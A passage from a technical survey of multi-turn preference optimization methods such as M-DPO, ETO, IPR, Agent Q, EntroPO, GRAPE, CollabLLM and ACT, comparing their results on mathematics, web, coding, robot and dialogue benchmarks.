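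| Training | Gemma-1.1-7B | CodeGemma-1.1-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned start | 77.5 / 46.1 | 77.3 / 46.4 | 77.8 / 42.7 | 84.1 / 51.0 |
| Rejection sampling | 79.2 / 47.3 | 78.8 / 48.4 | 79.8 / 43.7 | 84.2 / 52.6 |
| DPO, unmasked | 81.7 / 48.9 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 85.2 / 53.1 |
| M-DPO | 83.9 / 51.2 | 81.5 / 50.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 | 86.3 / 54.5 |
| KTO, unmasked | 80.6 / 49.0 | 80.2 / 48.6 | 81.3 / 46.3 | 85.4 / 52.9 |
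| M-KTO | 82.1 / 49.5 | 81.6 / 49.6 | 81.7 / 46.7 | 86.1 / 54.5 |

Averaged over the four models, M-DPO raised scores by 4.3 points on each test, while rejection sampling raised them by about 1.4. Rejection sampling trains only on correct attempts, so the incorrect attempts that M-DPO also uses contributed a good deal to its gain. The models had already imitated many correct solutions during fine-tuning, so they probably had little to gain from imitating more.

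Masking helped in all 16 comparisons, by an average of 1.9 points for DPO and 0.9 for KTO. Without a mask, the loss can fall because the model gets worse at predicting the error message in a failed attempt, even if the faulty code remains just as likely. Xiong and colleagues also mention poorly written code that produced very long, abnormal output, which adds many irrelevant tokens to an unmasked loss.

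The choice between M-DPO and M-KTO mattered less. M-DPO led clearly only with Gemma-1.1, by 1.8 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH. With the other three models, the two methods scored within a point of each other. M-KTO mostly used settings chosen for M-DPO. The table reports no repeated runs, and the limited number of test problems alone gives each score a standard error of about 1 point on GSM8K and 0.7 on MATH.

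### Which parts of the recipe mattered

Xiong and colleagues varied the recipe with Gemma-1.1:

| Version of M-DPO | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe, $\beta = 0.1$ | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| First round only | 81.5 | 49.1 |
| First two rounds | 82.5 | 49.7 |
| Fixed reference policy | 79.9 | 48.0 |
| $\beta = 0.01$ | 81.7 | 50.1 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 82.8 | 49.7 |
| All attempts from the newest model | 83.1 | 49.5 |
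| 12 attempts per problem | 83.5 | 51.2 |
| 6 attempts per problem | 82.0 | 49.2 |
| With an added fine-tuning loss | 81.7 | 49.5 |

The first round produced about 60% of the total gain. Unlike in the REFUEL experiments, later rounds still helped noticeably. But each round also introduced new math problems, and no run used all 60,000 in a single round, so the later gains may come partly from more varied problems and not only from fresher attempts.

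Keeping the original reference policy for all three rounds, instead of updating it, lowered scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.2 on MATH. Xiong and colleagues suspect that a fixed reference limits the model's improvement, while an updated one lets it optimize the reward without a lasting penalty. This explanation is doubtful because the penalty is small. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. It would solve a problem more than 99% of the time even if the reference policy solved it only 1% of the time.

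A more likely reason is that updating the reference resets every log-ratio to zero, so each pair starts the round with half the maximum gradient. With a fixed reference, the model may already rank many new pairs correctly by a wide margin, and those pairs contribute almost nothing to the gradient. This would explain slower progress, but not why the run with a fixed reference finished below the first-round scores in the table. Both versions use the same reference in the first round, so something in the later rounds apparently lowered the fixed-reference run's scores, unless the difference is due to chance.

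Iterative training also depends on varied attempts. The share of correct attempts rose from 47% in the first round to 76% in the last, and the attempts became less varied. The smallest $\beta$ gave the largest improvement in the first round, but its later gains were smaller, probably because the model's attempts lost variety too quickly. When the newest model made all the attempts, accuracy on MATH stopped improving in the third round. Adding some attempts from the previous model prevented this.

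Twelve attempts per problem gave nearly the same accuracy as thirty. Six gave lower accuracy because they covered only 60% of the problems in the first round, compared with 83% for twelve and 92.5% for thirty.

The added fine-tuning loss, which protected Agentic-DPO from a large drop in accuracy, made M-DPO worse. It did help when the starting model had been fine-tuned for only 100 steps, raising accuracy after one round from 57.8% to 61.0% on GSM8K and from 27.9% to 30.1% on MATH. This suggests that the added loss mainly makes up for insufficient fine-tuning. In the full recipe, a small learning rate mattered more for stability. At a rate of $10^{-6}$ the model's reasoning collapsed after a few steps, while rates of $2 \times 10^{-7}$ and $4 \times 10^{-7}$ worked.

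Preference training made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, but it hardly helped them solve new ones. When Xiong and colleagues allowed more than 16 attempts per problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, the trained models did about as well as the fine-tuned model they started from. This fits the way M-DPO builds its data, because a problem enters training only if at least one attempt was correct.

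### Later training with an interpreter

The scores from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. By April 2025, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO solved 81.3% of Math500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, without an interpreter. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) describes how tool-integrated reasoning has shifted towards reinforcement learning. One of its examples is ReTool, which first fine-tunes a model on solutions with code and then applies reinforcement learning while an interpreter runs the model's code. *ToRL* (2025) skips the fine-tuning and applies reinforcement learning directly to a base model. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) trains Qwen3-8B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, once with code and once with text alone.

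GRPO makes fuller use of the attempts than M-DPO because it weights each one by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If one of four attempts is correct, it gets a weight of about 1.7 and the others each get about −0.6. M-DPO would keep the correct attempt and only one of the three incorrect ones.

Some recent methods reward more than the final answer. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) introduces group turn policy optimization, which gives each turn its own reward. It improved on GRPO by a relative average of 3.0% across five mathematics tests. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) optimizes for fewer tool calls as well as accuracy. Its mathematics baselines include three agents trained with GRPO and none trained with DPO. M-DPO,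 as tested, cannot directly favour shorter solutions because it never pairs two correct attempts.

Reducing tool calls may not always require an explicit reward for fewer calls. In *RTPO* (2026), reinforcement learning reduced Qwen3-8B's tool calls on mathematics problems while accuracy rose. The paper's explanation is that before this training, the model had used code mostly to check the same results repeatedly.

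Online training with tools can also be unstable. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), which uses the number puzzle Countdown, reports GRPO results from step 30 because the model moved far from its fine-tuned starting point after about 35 steps.

Xiong and colleagues did not train their models with PPO or GRPO, so their results can't settle whether online reinforcement learning would have done better than M-DPO. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared iterative DPO with online methods on one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but without an interpreter. The scores are percentages, averaged over 16 answers per problem:

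| Training | Math500 | Minerva Math | Olympiad Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 11.0 | 18.6 | 23.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 76.0 | 31.2 | 39.3 | 48.8 |
| Rejection sampling | 77.4 | 40.8 | 38.6 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 79.0 | 39.3 | 39.1 | 52.5 |
| GRPO | 81.3 | 45.5 | 42.2 | 56.3 |

Iterative DPO had the lowest average of the trained models, mainly because of its low score on Minerva Math. It matched PPO on Olympiad Bench. The DPO run used a different codebase, so the loss function may not explain the whole gap.

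The same paper attributes most of GRPO's advantage over simpler online reinforcement learning to ignoring problems on which every answer is wrong. This can't explain GRPO's lead over DPO, which also ignores such problems because they provide no preference pairs.

Without an interpreter, rejection sampling did better than iterative DPO in the 2025 experiment, the reverse of the 2024 result with one. This may be because the 2025 experiment started from a base model that had not yet been fine-tuned on correct solutions. Fresher data may also have helped, since rejection sampling generated new answers after every 1,024 problems in 2025, compared with about every 20,000 in 2024.

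## How well does it work for web, household, robot and software agents?

Tasks on websites, in households and in code repositories usually take more turns than mathematics problems, and it isn't always clear which step caused an attempt to fail.

### Learning from failed attempts

Song and colleagues call their training loop exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO). The agent first imitates experts, then trains on pairs of attempts, one its own and one an expert's. In each later round, the newest agent attempts the tasks again and serves as the reference policy.

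The table gives average rewards, multiplied by 100, for Llama-2-7B-Chat. "Best of ten" means the fine-tuned agent makes ten attempts and keeps the one with the highest reward.

| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on experts | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Same agent, best of ten | 63.8 | 70.2 | 57.6 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
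| Rejection sampling | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ETO's largest gain, 12 points, came on the unseen ScienceWorld tasks. An agent that practised boiling water may have to boil lead in these tasks, so memorizing the expert's actions helps less. On the unseen ALFWorld tasks, the gain was seven more successes out of 134. Later, replacing ETO's loss with DMPO changed results on these three benchmarks much less than ETO's learning from failures had.

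With ETO, scores on WebShop and ScienceWorld rose for two rounds and began to fall after the third. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and the next two left the agent worse than the fine-tuned model it started from. Song and colleagues blame overfitting, because every round uses the same tasks and expert trajectories. M-DPO still improved in its third round, but it used new problems in each round and took its preferred attempts from the model itself. Because ETO reuses the same expert text as the preferred example in every round, the agent may also learn to recognize the expert's wording instead of better actions.

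The loop depends on the imitation stage. In one WebShop experiment, an untuned Llama model generated both attempts in each preference pair, and training on those pairs lowered its reward from 17.9 to 12.5. Fine-tuning the same model on its own successful attempts raised the reward to 48.4, and adding ETO afterwards raised it to 51.2.

ETO also treats a failed attempt as wrong from its first turn, which Song and colleagues list as a limitation. They tried comparing single steps instead. The agent followed the expert's trajectory up to some step and chose its own action there, and the final reward determined whether that action was labelled good or bad. The WebShop reward fell to 8.3. With a learning rate ten times smaller and $\beta$ raised from 0.1 to 0.5, it recovered to 62.8, still slightly below the starting point. This is probably because, as they also suggest, one final reward is a poor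 measure of the quality of one action.

### Scoring steps with repeated continuations

Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, reduced this noise by continuing from each action five times. Their method is called IPR. (The lead author shares a surname with the lead author of the M-DPO paper, but this is a different group.)

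At each step of an expert trajectory, the current agent proposes its own action. The original fine-tuned agent then finishes the task five times after the expert's action and five times after the agent's. The score of an action is the average final reward:

$$\hat{Q}(s_t,a_t) = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{i=1}^{5} r(\tau_i)$$

Suppose the five attempts after the expert's action earn 1, 1, 0.5, 1 and 1, while those after the agent's action earn 0.5, 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The actions' scores are the averages, 0.9 and 0.5. IPR counts the agent's action as a mistake if the gap between the scores exceeds a threshold and the agent's own attempt also ended with a lower reward than the expert's. It then pairs the expert's trajectory from that step onward with the agent's, so its "step-level" loss also covers every later action. Training adds this loss to ETO's whole-trajectory loss and to an ordinary fine-tuning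 loss on the preferred trajectories.

The original agent finishes the tasks in every round, so the scores don't reflect anything that the trained agent has learned since.

In InterCodeSQL, the new benchmark in the next table, an agent answers questions by querying a database. The scores are again average rewards for a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
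|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on experts | 60.2 | 54.9 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 57.2 | 68.6 | 72.4 |
| IPR | 71.3 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 74.7 |
| IPR without the step-level loss | 66.4 | 58.0 | – | 70.2 |
| IPR without the fine-tuning loss | 61.8 | 31.7 | – | 64.9 |

ETO's scores on WebShop and ALFWorld match those in the original ETO paper to the decimal, so they were probably taken from it. But the two projects used training sets of different sizes, and their fine-tuned agents differ by 2.9 points on WebShop. The ablation is a cleaner comparison. Removing the step-level loss lowered scores by 3.3 to 4.9 points, which is good evidence that the step scores helped.

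The fine-tuning loss mattered even more. Without it, the agent scored far lower on InterCodeSQL than it had before preference training. Similarly, the same loss prevented a large drop in accuracy in Agentic-DPO. ETO's step-level experiment used neither repeated continuations nor a fine-tuning loss, which may partly explain why it failed.

IPR kept improving for more rounds than ETO did, but its WebShop score fell in the fifth. Its scores over the five rounds were 63.6, 63.7, 68.2, 71.3 and 68.1, and it overtook ETO only in the third. The main results for both methods use the best round, which makes them somewhat optimistic.

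On WebShop, Xiong and colleagues checked the step labels against a hand-written rule that scores each page by how well it matches the request. The labels agreed with the rule in up to 82% of pairs, but producing them made training take three times as long as with ETO. A faster version replaced fresh continuations with a reward model trained on 70,000 scored actions. It scored 68.9 on WebShop, and its lead over ETO was less than half of IPR's.

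### Searching a tree of web pages

IPR needs an expert trajectory to branch from. Agent Q, by Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Q*, instead lets a model explore websites with Monte Carlo tree search. On each page the model proposes several actions. The same model, prompted as a critic, then ranks them by choosing the most useful, removing it from the list and choosing again. The search next tries the action with the highest value of

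$$\hat{Q}(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{1 + N(s')}}$$

Here $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ is the average success of past attempts that took the action, $N(s)$ counts visits to the current page, and $N(s')$ counts visits to the page that the action leads to. The number $c$ controls how much the search favours actions it has tried less often. Suppose $c = 1$ and one action has succeeded in six of ten attempts, while another has succeeded in one of two. Their values are 1.08 and 1.41, so the search tries the second action next. When an attempt ends, its result (1 for success, 0 for failure) updates the average of every action along the way.

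An action's final score is a weighted average of its success rate in the tree and the critic's ranking. Two actions on the same page become a preference pair if their scores differ by enough. Unlike IPR, Agent Q compares only the two actions, not the steps that follow them. Each action includes the agent's written reasoning as well as its click or typed text.

Putta and colleagues tested the method on WebShop and on live restaurant bookings on the OpenTable website. They counted only exact product matches on WebShop, so the percentages below are not comparable with the average rewards above. They started from a tuned version of Mixtral-8x7B for WebShop and from Llama-3-70B-Instruct for OpenTable.

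| Agent | WebShop | OpenTable |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.6 | 18.6 |
| Fine-tuned on successful attempts | 31.3 | 67.2 |
| Trajectory-level DPO | 40.6 | 71.8 |
| Agent Q | 41.5 | 81.7 |
| Search without preference training | 48.4 | 84.3 |
| Agent Q with search | 50.5 | 95.4 |

(The main text gives 40.6 for DPO on WebShop, but a figure caption gives 37.5. The 41.5 for Agent Q adds the stated gain of 0.9 points to the first number.)

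On WebShop, search at test time raised the starting model's success rate by 19.8 points, while training without search raised it by 12.9. When both used search, the trained model scored only 2.1 points higher than the starting model, about one standard error for 1,087 test tasks. Search fixes a weakness of the DPO-trained agent, which seldom looked past the first page of results before picking a product.

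Training mattered more on OpenTable, where it raised the success rate from 18.6% to 81.7%, the paper's headline result. A single round of fine-tuning on 600 successful attempts produced 48.6 of those 63.1 points. Starting from the fine-tuned model, trajectory-level DPO added 4.6 points and Agent Q added 14.5. Agent Q reached 75.2% when its tree used only final results, without the critic, so the critic's rankings contributed 6.5 points. Adding search to the trained agent gained another 13.7 points.

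The scores with search call for some caution. The search as described learns from the final reward of each attempt. If it also did so at test time, the agent had information that a real user's request would not provide. On OpenTable, GPT-4-V determined the reward by checking the date, party size, contact details and final click from a screenshot and the history. It was the judge in both training and testing, so any booking it wrongly accepted would count as a success in both.

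### Choosing among several software repairs

SWE-bench tests agents on real problems reported on GitHub. The agent explores a copy of the repository, edits the code and submits a patch, and the benchmark runs tests to check whether the patch works. The two common versions are Verified, with 500 problems, and Lite, with 300.

Since patches stay in a test environment until submission, an agent can write several and submit the most promising. This helps only if the attempts differ, and preference training tends to make them more alike. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, therefore add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's choices are. Their method is called EntroPO. With $\lambda$ for the weight of the bonus, its DPO version uses

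$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(B_\theta(\tau^w) - B_\theta(\tau^l)\big)$$

$$B_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \Big((\beta + \lambda) \log \pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h \mid s_h)\Big)$$

With $\lambda = 0$, this is the M-DPO loss. Like that loss, it assumes that the history determines the observations, which is reasonable for commands in a sealed software environment. The optimal policy becomes

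$$\pi^*(\tau \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid x)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\, e^{r(\tau)/(\beta+\lambda)}$$

Suppose two repairs work, but the reference policy is 40 times as likely to write the first. Ordinary DPO aims for a policy that keeps this ratio. With the settings used in the experiments, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, EntroPO reduces it to about 29. The effect is stronger for long attempts, because their probabilities can differ much more. A ratio of $e^{50}$ shrinks by a factor of about 94.

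The bonus can shrink the initial gradient when the rejected attempt is much longer than the preferred one. Ordinary DPO starts with a margin of zero because the policy still equals the reference, whereas EntroPO starts with a margin of $\lambda$ times the difference between the two attempts' log-probabilities. If the rejected attempt contains 1,000 more tokens, with an average log-probability of −0.3 each, the margin starts at 3 and the gradient factor falls from 0.5 to 0.05. This could explain why Yu and colleagues found that gradients vanish when the entropy weight is too large.

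They first fine-tuned each model on successful attempts by a larger model, GLM-4.5. They then collected attempts from both models on other problems and labelled each attempt by whether its patch passed the tests. They trained both a DPO version and a KTO version. KTO needs less memory because it processes one attempt at a time.

At test time, the selection procedure generates 16 attempts and filters them by whether they finished properly, their regression test results, a trained verifier model's score, and their length. The benchmark's own tests grade only the selected patch, so the procedure doesn't require knowing the answer. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved on Verified, then on Lite.

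| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuned | EntroPO-DPO | EntroPO-KTO | EntroPO-KTO, selected from 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.7 / 1.2 | 2.4 / 1.3 | 4.9 / 4.7 | 5.2 / 4.8 | 11.5 / 10.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 7.1 / 6.0 | 7.0 / 5.9 | 10.5 / 10.4 | 10.1 / 10.4 | 17.6 / 14.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 37.7 / 28.0 | 43.8 / 33.9 | 49.8 / 43.7 | 51.6 / 44.0 | 59.4 / 49.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 51.4 / 43.5 | 51.5 / 43.9 | 52.5 / 44.6 | 53.5 / 44.9 | 58.7 / 48.4 |

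On Verified, preference training and selection each added 7.8 points for Qwen3-Coder. GLM-4.5-Air gained 2.0 points from preference training and 5.2 from selection. Yu and colleagues attribute the smaller training gain to a memory-saving form of fine-tuning. GLM-4.5-Air may also have had less to learn from the attempts of GLM-4.5, its larger relative.

Unlike the table, a separate comparison with M-DPO isolates the effect of the entropy bonus. EntroPO scored higher with one attempt, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. Raising the sampling temperature of a model trained without the bonus didn't have the same effect, and high temperatures lowered its scores. Variety among working repairs helps, but more random sampling also produces more broken repairs.

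SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. It found that at least 59.4% of these problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. Some of the benchmark's problems had also appeared in leading models' training data. Both flaws affect rankings of different models more than comparisons of one model before and after preference training, so EntroPO's gains are more informative than its leaderboard rank.

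### When the actions are movements

A robot policy takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs a movement. *GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applied the trajectory-level loss to OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that represents movements as tokens from a small fixed set. OpenVLA assigns a probability to every token, so the log-ratios are as easy to compute as for text.

Tokens represent movements imperfectly, however. Suppose they represent distances in steps of one millimetre. Moving 51 mm is nearly as good as moving 50 mm, but the loss treats the two as unrelated tokens, just as it treats 50 mm and 200 mm. Other robot models avoid rounding movements to tokens by using diffusion, which refines random noise into a sequence of movements. These models don't directly provide the probability of a movement, so DPO has to use an approximation of it. Zhang and colleagues say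 their method extends easily to diffusion models, but they trained only OpenVLA.

The state is also different, because OpenVLA receives the current image but not the history, and the image doesn't show everything that matters. The same grip may hold once and slip the next time, so the outcome is partly random given the policy's input. The transition noise then no longer vanishes, and the GRAPE derivation doesn't correct for it.

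Robot tasks also allow finer judgments than success or failure. GRAPE uses a vision-language model to divide a task into stages, such as grasping an object and moving it to a pot. A language model then writes a cost function for each stage, for example a penalty for collisions. With $C_i$ for the cost of stage $i$, the external reward is

$$R_{\text{ext}} = \prod_{i=1}^{S} e^{-C_i}$$

Zhang and colleagues chose this form because problems in an early stage tend to spoil the later ones. But the product equals $e^{-(C_1 + \cdots + C_S)}$, so a collision in the first stage counts no more than one in the last. The complete score adds a bonus for success and the model's log-probability for the attempt. GRAPE pairs the best attempts at each task with the worst, trains on the pairs, and repeats with new attempts.

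On a real robot arm, the trained model succeeded in 50.3% of trials across 30 tasks. OpenVLA succeeded in 32.3% after fine-tuning alone and in 39.3% after DPO with preferences for individual steps. On the four familiar tasks, the trained model succeeded in 67.5% of trials, compared with 45% for fine-tuning alone and 50% for DPO. The paper's headline gains of more than 50% are relative increases.

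The ranking contributed substantially to these gains. In simulation, the average success rate was 43.1% with the complete score and 34.6% when the pairs were randomly chosen successes and failures. Changing the costs also changed what the robot learned. The next table gives the real-world results of three versions.

| Training | Collision rate, % | Average steps | Success rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
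| Fine-tuned only | 53.3 | 142 | 34.6 |
| GRAPE for task completion | 38.6 | 132 | 58.5 |
| GRAPE for safety | 29.8 | 146 | 54.3 |
| GRAPE for efficiency | 58.5 | 126 | 51.7 |

The safety version collided least often, but its success rate was about 4 points lower than the task-completion version's. The efficiency version took the fewest steps but collided more often than the model did before preference training, so a developer who ranks attempts by speed also has to penalize collisions.

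*World Modeling Makes a Better Planner* (2025) applies preferences to high-level planning for a simulated robot. Its method, dual preference optimization, trains the model both to choose actions and to predict the state that follows, whereas M-DPO masks observations. A tree search in the simulator supplies the preference pairs for each step. Learning to predict states could help the model reject a plan before carrying it out. The 7-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-4o on VoTa-Bench, the paper's own benchmark. However, a model trained in the benchmark's environments would probably have an advantage over a general model even without the prediction task.

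### Why the same method suits some settings better

The settings differ in ways that affect both the mathematics and the data:

| Setting | Usual length | Randomness | Starting again | Success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 5 to 7 turns | very little | restart the simulation | fixed rule, graded from 0 to 1 |
| ALFWorld | about 10 turns | very little | restart the simulation | fixed rule, success or failure |
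| OpenTable | about 14 steps | available tables change | cancel any completed booking | GPT-4-V's judgment |
| SWE-bench | up to 200 turns in the EntroPO tests | very little | copy the repository again | tests, some of them flawed |
| Robot arm | about 125 to 145 steps | grip and position vary | put the objects back | success check and generated costs |

Putta and colleagues attribute Agent Q's larger gain on OpenTable to the length of the task, since a final result gives less information about each step when there are more steps. IPR's results don't follow this pattern. It beat ETO by 3.9 points on WebShop and by about 2 points on ALFWorld, where expert trajectories are about twice as long. The reason may be that WebShop gives partial credit, so five continuations can reveal a small difference between two actions, while ALFWorld gives only 0 or 1. IPR therefore required a gap of 0.5 to count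 a step as a mistake on ALFWorld, compared with 0.01 on WebShop.

Randomness matters most on live websites and real robots. If someone else books a restaurant's last table between an agent's two attempts to reserve it, the trajectory-level loss penalizes the second attempt's turns for the failure, even though they did not cause it. Agent Q reduces this error by averaging the results of several attempts after each action, but this requires the agent to return to the same page.

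Step-level methods need to return to intermediate states throughout a task, which is easy in a simulator. With a physical robot, a person can put objects back at their starting positions, but recreating the exact moment when a cup began to slip is much harder. Whole-trajectory comparisons are therefore the practical choice for physical robots, even where they give less precise feedback.

The same constraint applies after training. A coding agent can write 16 patches and discard 15 of them, but Putta and colleagues warn that an agent searching on live websites may make mistakes that are hard to reverse, particularly with payments and emails. They suggest adding safety checks and human supervision.

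## How well does it work for negotiation, persuasion and assistance over several turns?

People are less predictable than a code interpreter. A buyer in a hurry may accept an offer that a buyer with a cheaper option elsewhere would refuse, so the transition noise is not zero. In a negotiation, the other side may also want the opposite of the model's goal. When the aim is to comfort or persuade someone, no program can check the result, so a person or another model has to judge it.

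Assistance is the easiest of the three, because the user and the assistant want the same thing and a program can often check the finished work.

### Scoring a reply by the conversation that follows

In one coding example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. An untrained model writes one that also removes common words, which the user didn't want. A trained model first asks which options the user prefers. A judge of immediate helpfulness rates the untrained model's reply higher. Both replies score zero when the code is tested, because one is wrong and the other contains no code.

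Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore score a reply by simulating what comes next. For a simulated conversation $\tau$, the reward is

$$R(\tau) = S(\tau) - \min\big(\lambda\, n(\tau),\, 1\big) + I(\tau)$$

$S$ measures success at the task, $n$ is the number of tokens, $\lambda$ sets the penalty for length, and $I$ is a language model's rating of how interactive the assistant was, from 0 to 1. A reply's score is the average reward over three continuations of up to two turns each. In the coding example, the question scores much higher than the premature answer with this look-ahead.

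The offline data come from a simple procedure:

1. GPT-4o-mini plays a user who knows the goal but describes it vaguely, and GPT-4o writes several replies.
2. Simulated continuations give each reply a score.
3. A higher-scoring reply becomes the preferred one and a lower-scoring reply the rejected one.
4. The conversation continues from the preferred reply, and the process repeats.

The preference data cover about 2,300 to 2,600 turns for each of three tasks: editing documents, writing code and solving mathematics problems. Offline DPO trains Llama-3.1-8B on these pairs. Online DPO continues from that model and scores replies by simulating conversations with the model itself, so asking a question raises a reply's score only if the model can use the answer.

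The table shows the results with simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated interactivity, and its ratings, rescaled to 100, are listed in the same order as the three tasks.

| Training | Editing, BLEU | Code, % passed | Mathematics, % correct | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46 / 22 / 44 |
| None, prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 62 / 34 / 46 |
| Fine-tuned on the best replies | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 68 / 42 / 58 |
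| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 82 / 47 / 50 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92 / 52 / 60 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 78 / 41 / 52 |

The paper's headline gain of 18.5% in task performance is the average relative improvement of online DPO over prompting. The absolute gains are 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points, and the last amounts to eight of 200 problems. Moving from offline to online DPO added at most one point to any task score but 5 to 10 points to interactivity, which the training reward includes directly. PPO did best on documents and code, but it started from the fine-tuned model while online DPO started from the offline DPO model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

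Turning the scores into pairs also discards how much better one reply scored than the other. In the editing data, preferred replies scored 0.312 on average and rejected ones 0.246. With $\beta = 0.1$ and two replies that are equally likely under the reference policy, a difference of 0.066 justifies choosing the better one only about 66% of the time. The true difference is probably smaller, because a ranking based on three continuations favours replies whose continuations happened to be good.

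### Learning when to ask

Action-based contrastive self-training (ACT) trains a model to choose between asking a clarifying question and answering. *Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) starts from recorded conversations in which each assistant reply does one or the other. The recorded reply is the preferred one, and Gemini Ultra writes a rejected reply that does the opposite.

During training, the model also writes its own reply to each conversation history, and a classifier labels that reply as a question or an answer. If the model chose wrongly between asking and answering, its reply replaces the rejected reply in the preference pair. If it chose correctly, a simulated user responds to any questions until the model gives a final answer. That exchange becomes the preferred side of the pair if the answer is good enough, and the rejected side otherwise. The model trains on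 the updated pair with the DPO loss.

Chen and colleagues tested ACT on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, with very little data. The next table shows results on questions about financial tables and text. The first column scores the model's choice between asking and answering, using an F1 score that weights both actions equally. The other two measure how closely its final answers match the correct ones. Each cell gives the result with 50 training conversations, then with 250.

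| Training | Ask or answer | All final answers | Answers after a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 69.0 / 86.9 | 61.3 / 63.3 | 43.5 / 56.7 |
| Plain DPO | 59.4 / 87.7 | 45.2 / 62.5 | 35.6 / 57.4 |
| ACT | 82.2 / 89.6 | 61.9 / 65.7 | 57.2 / 62.0 |

Plain DPO used replies from a stronger Gemini model as preferred and from a weaker one as rejected. Those replies may differ in quality without differing in whether they ask a question, which probably explains the poor result with 50 conversations. An ablation supports this explanation, since choosing the actions in ACT's pairs at random lowered the first score from 82.2 to 63.2. Leaving out the simulated user barely changed that score but lowered the quality of answers after a question from 57.2 to 50.1, so the simulation mainly taught the model to use the user's replies to its questions.

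ACT's advantage over fine-tuning shrinks with more data. On database queries, ACT produced correct results in 43.6% of cases with 50 training conversations, compared with 21.9% for fine-tuning. With 250 conversations, the figures were 52.3% and 51.0%. Fine-tuning on all 14,000 available conversations reached 63.1%.

CollabLLM and ACT both had trouble judging when to ask for clarification on Abg-CoQA, a reading-comprehension test in which some questions are ambiguous. After training on coding tasks, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. The reported F1 scores imply that about 12% of the questions were ambiguous, so the model asked between three and four additional unnecessary questions for each additional useful one. Its share of correct decisions about whether to ask fell from about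 82% to 70%, while a model that never asked would score 88%. ACT's F1 scores, between 51 and 53, were also close to the 47 that a model would earn by never asking, though its final answers did improve. An unnecessary question may take a user only a few seconds to answer, so the right balance depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the need for clarification as objective, an assumption that can fail when labels are noisy.

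### Emotional support

In emotional support, even experts may disagree about which reply is better. *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) applies DPO to single turns, each combining a support strategy with a reply. Raters compared the preferred and rejected replies in its training data. They favoured the preferred reply on choice of strategy in 61% of cases and the rejected one in 15%. On empathy, the figures were 46% and 33%, so raters disagreed with the label in about four in ten of the comparisons that weren't ties.

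*DecoupledESC* (2025) criticizes combining strategy and wording in one preference, because a reply can choose the right strategy, such as asking about the person's feelings, and still phrase it badly. It optimizes the two separately. *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support* (2025) compares whole replies, trains in repeated rounds, and adds a fine-tuning loss on the preferred replies to stabilize DPO. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) argues for comparing parts of a dialogue, as SDPO does.

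### Negotiators and persuaders

When goals conflict, the best strategy depends on the opponent. Suppose a seller can split the difference for a guaranteed profit of 6, or hold firm and earn 10 if the buyer accepts and nothing otherwise. Accommodating buyers accept the firm price 90% of the time and tough buyers 30% of the time. If 90% of the simulated buyers are accommodating, holding firm earns 8.4 on average and training will favour it. If only 30% of real buyers are accommodating, holding firm earns 4.8 on average, which is less than splitting the difference.

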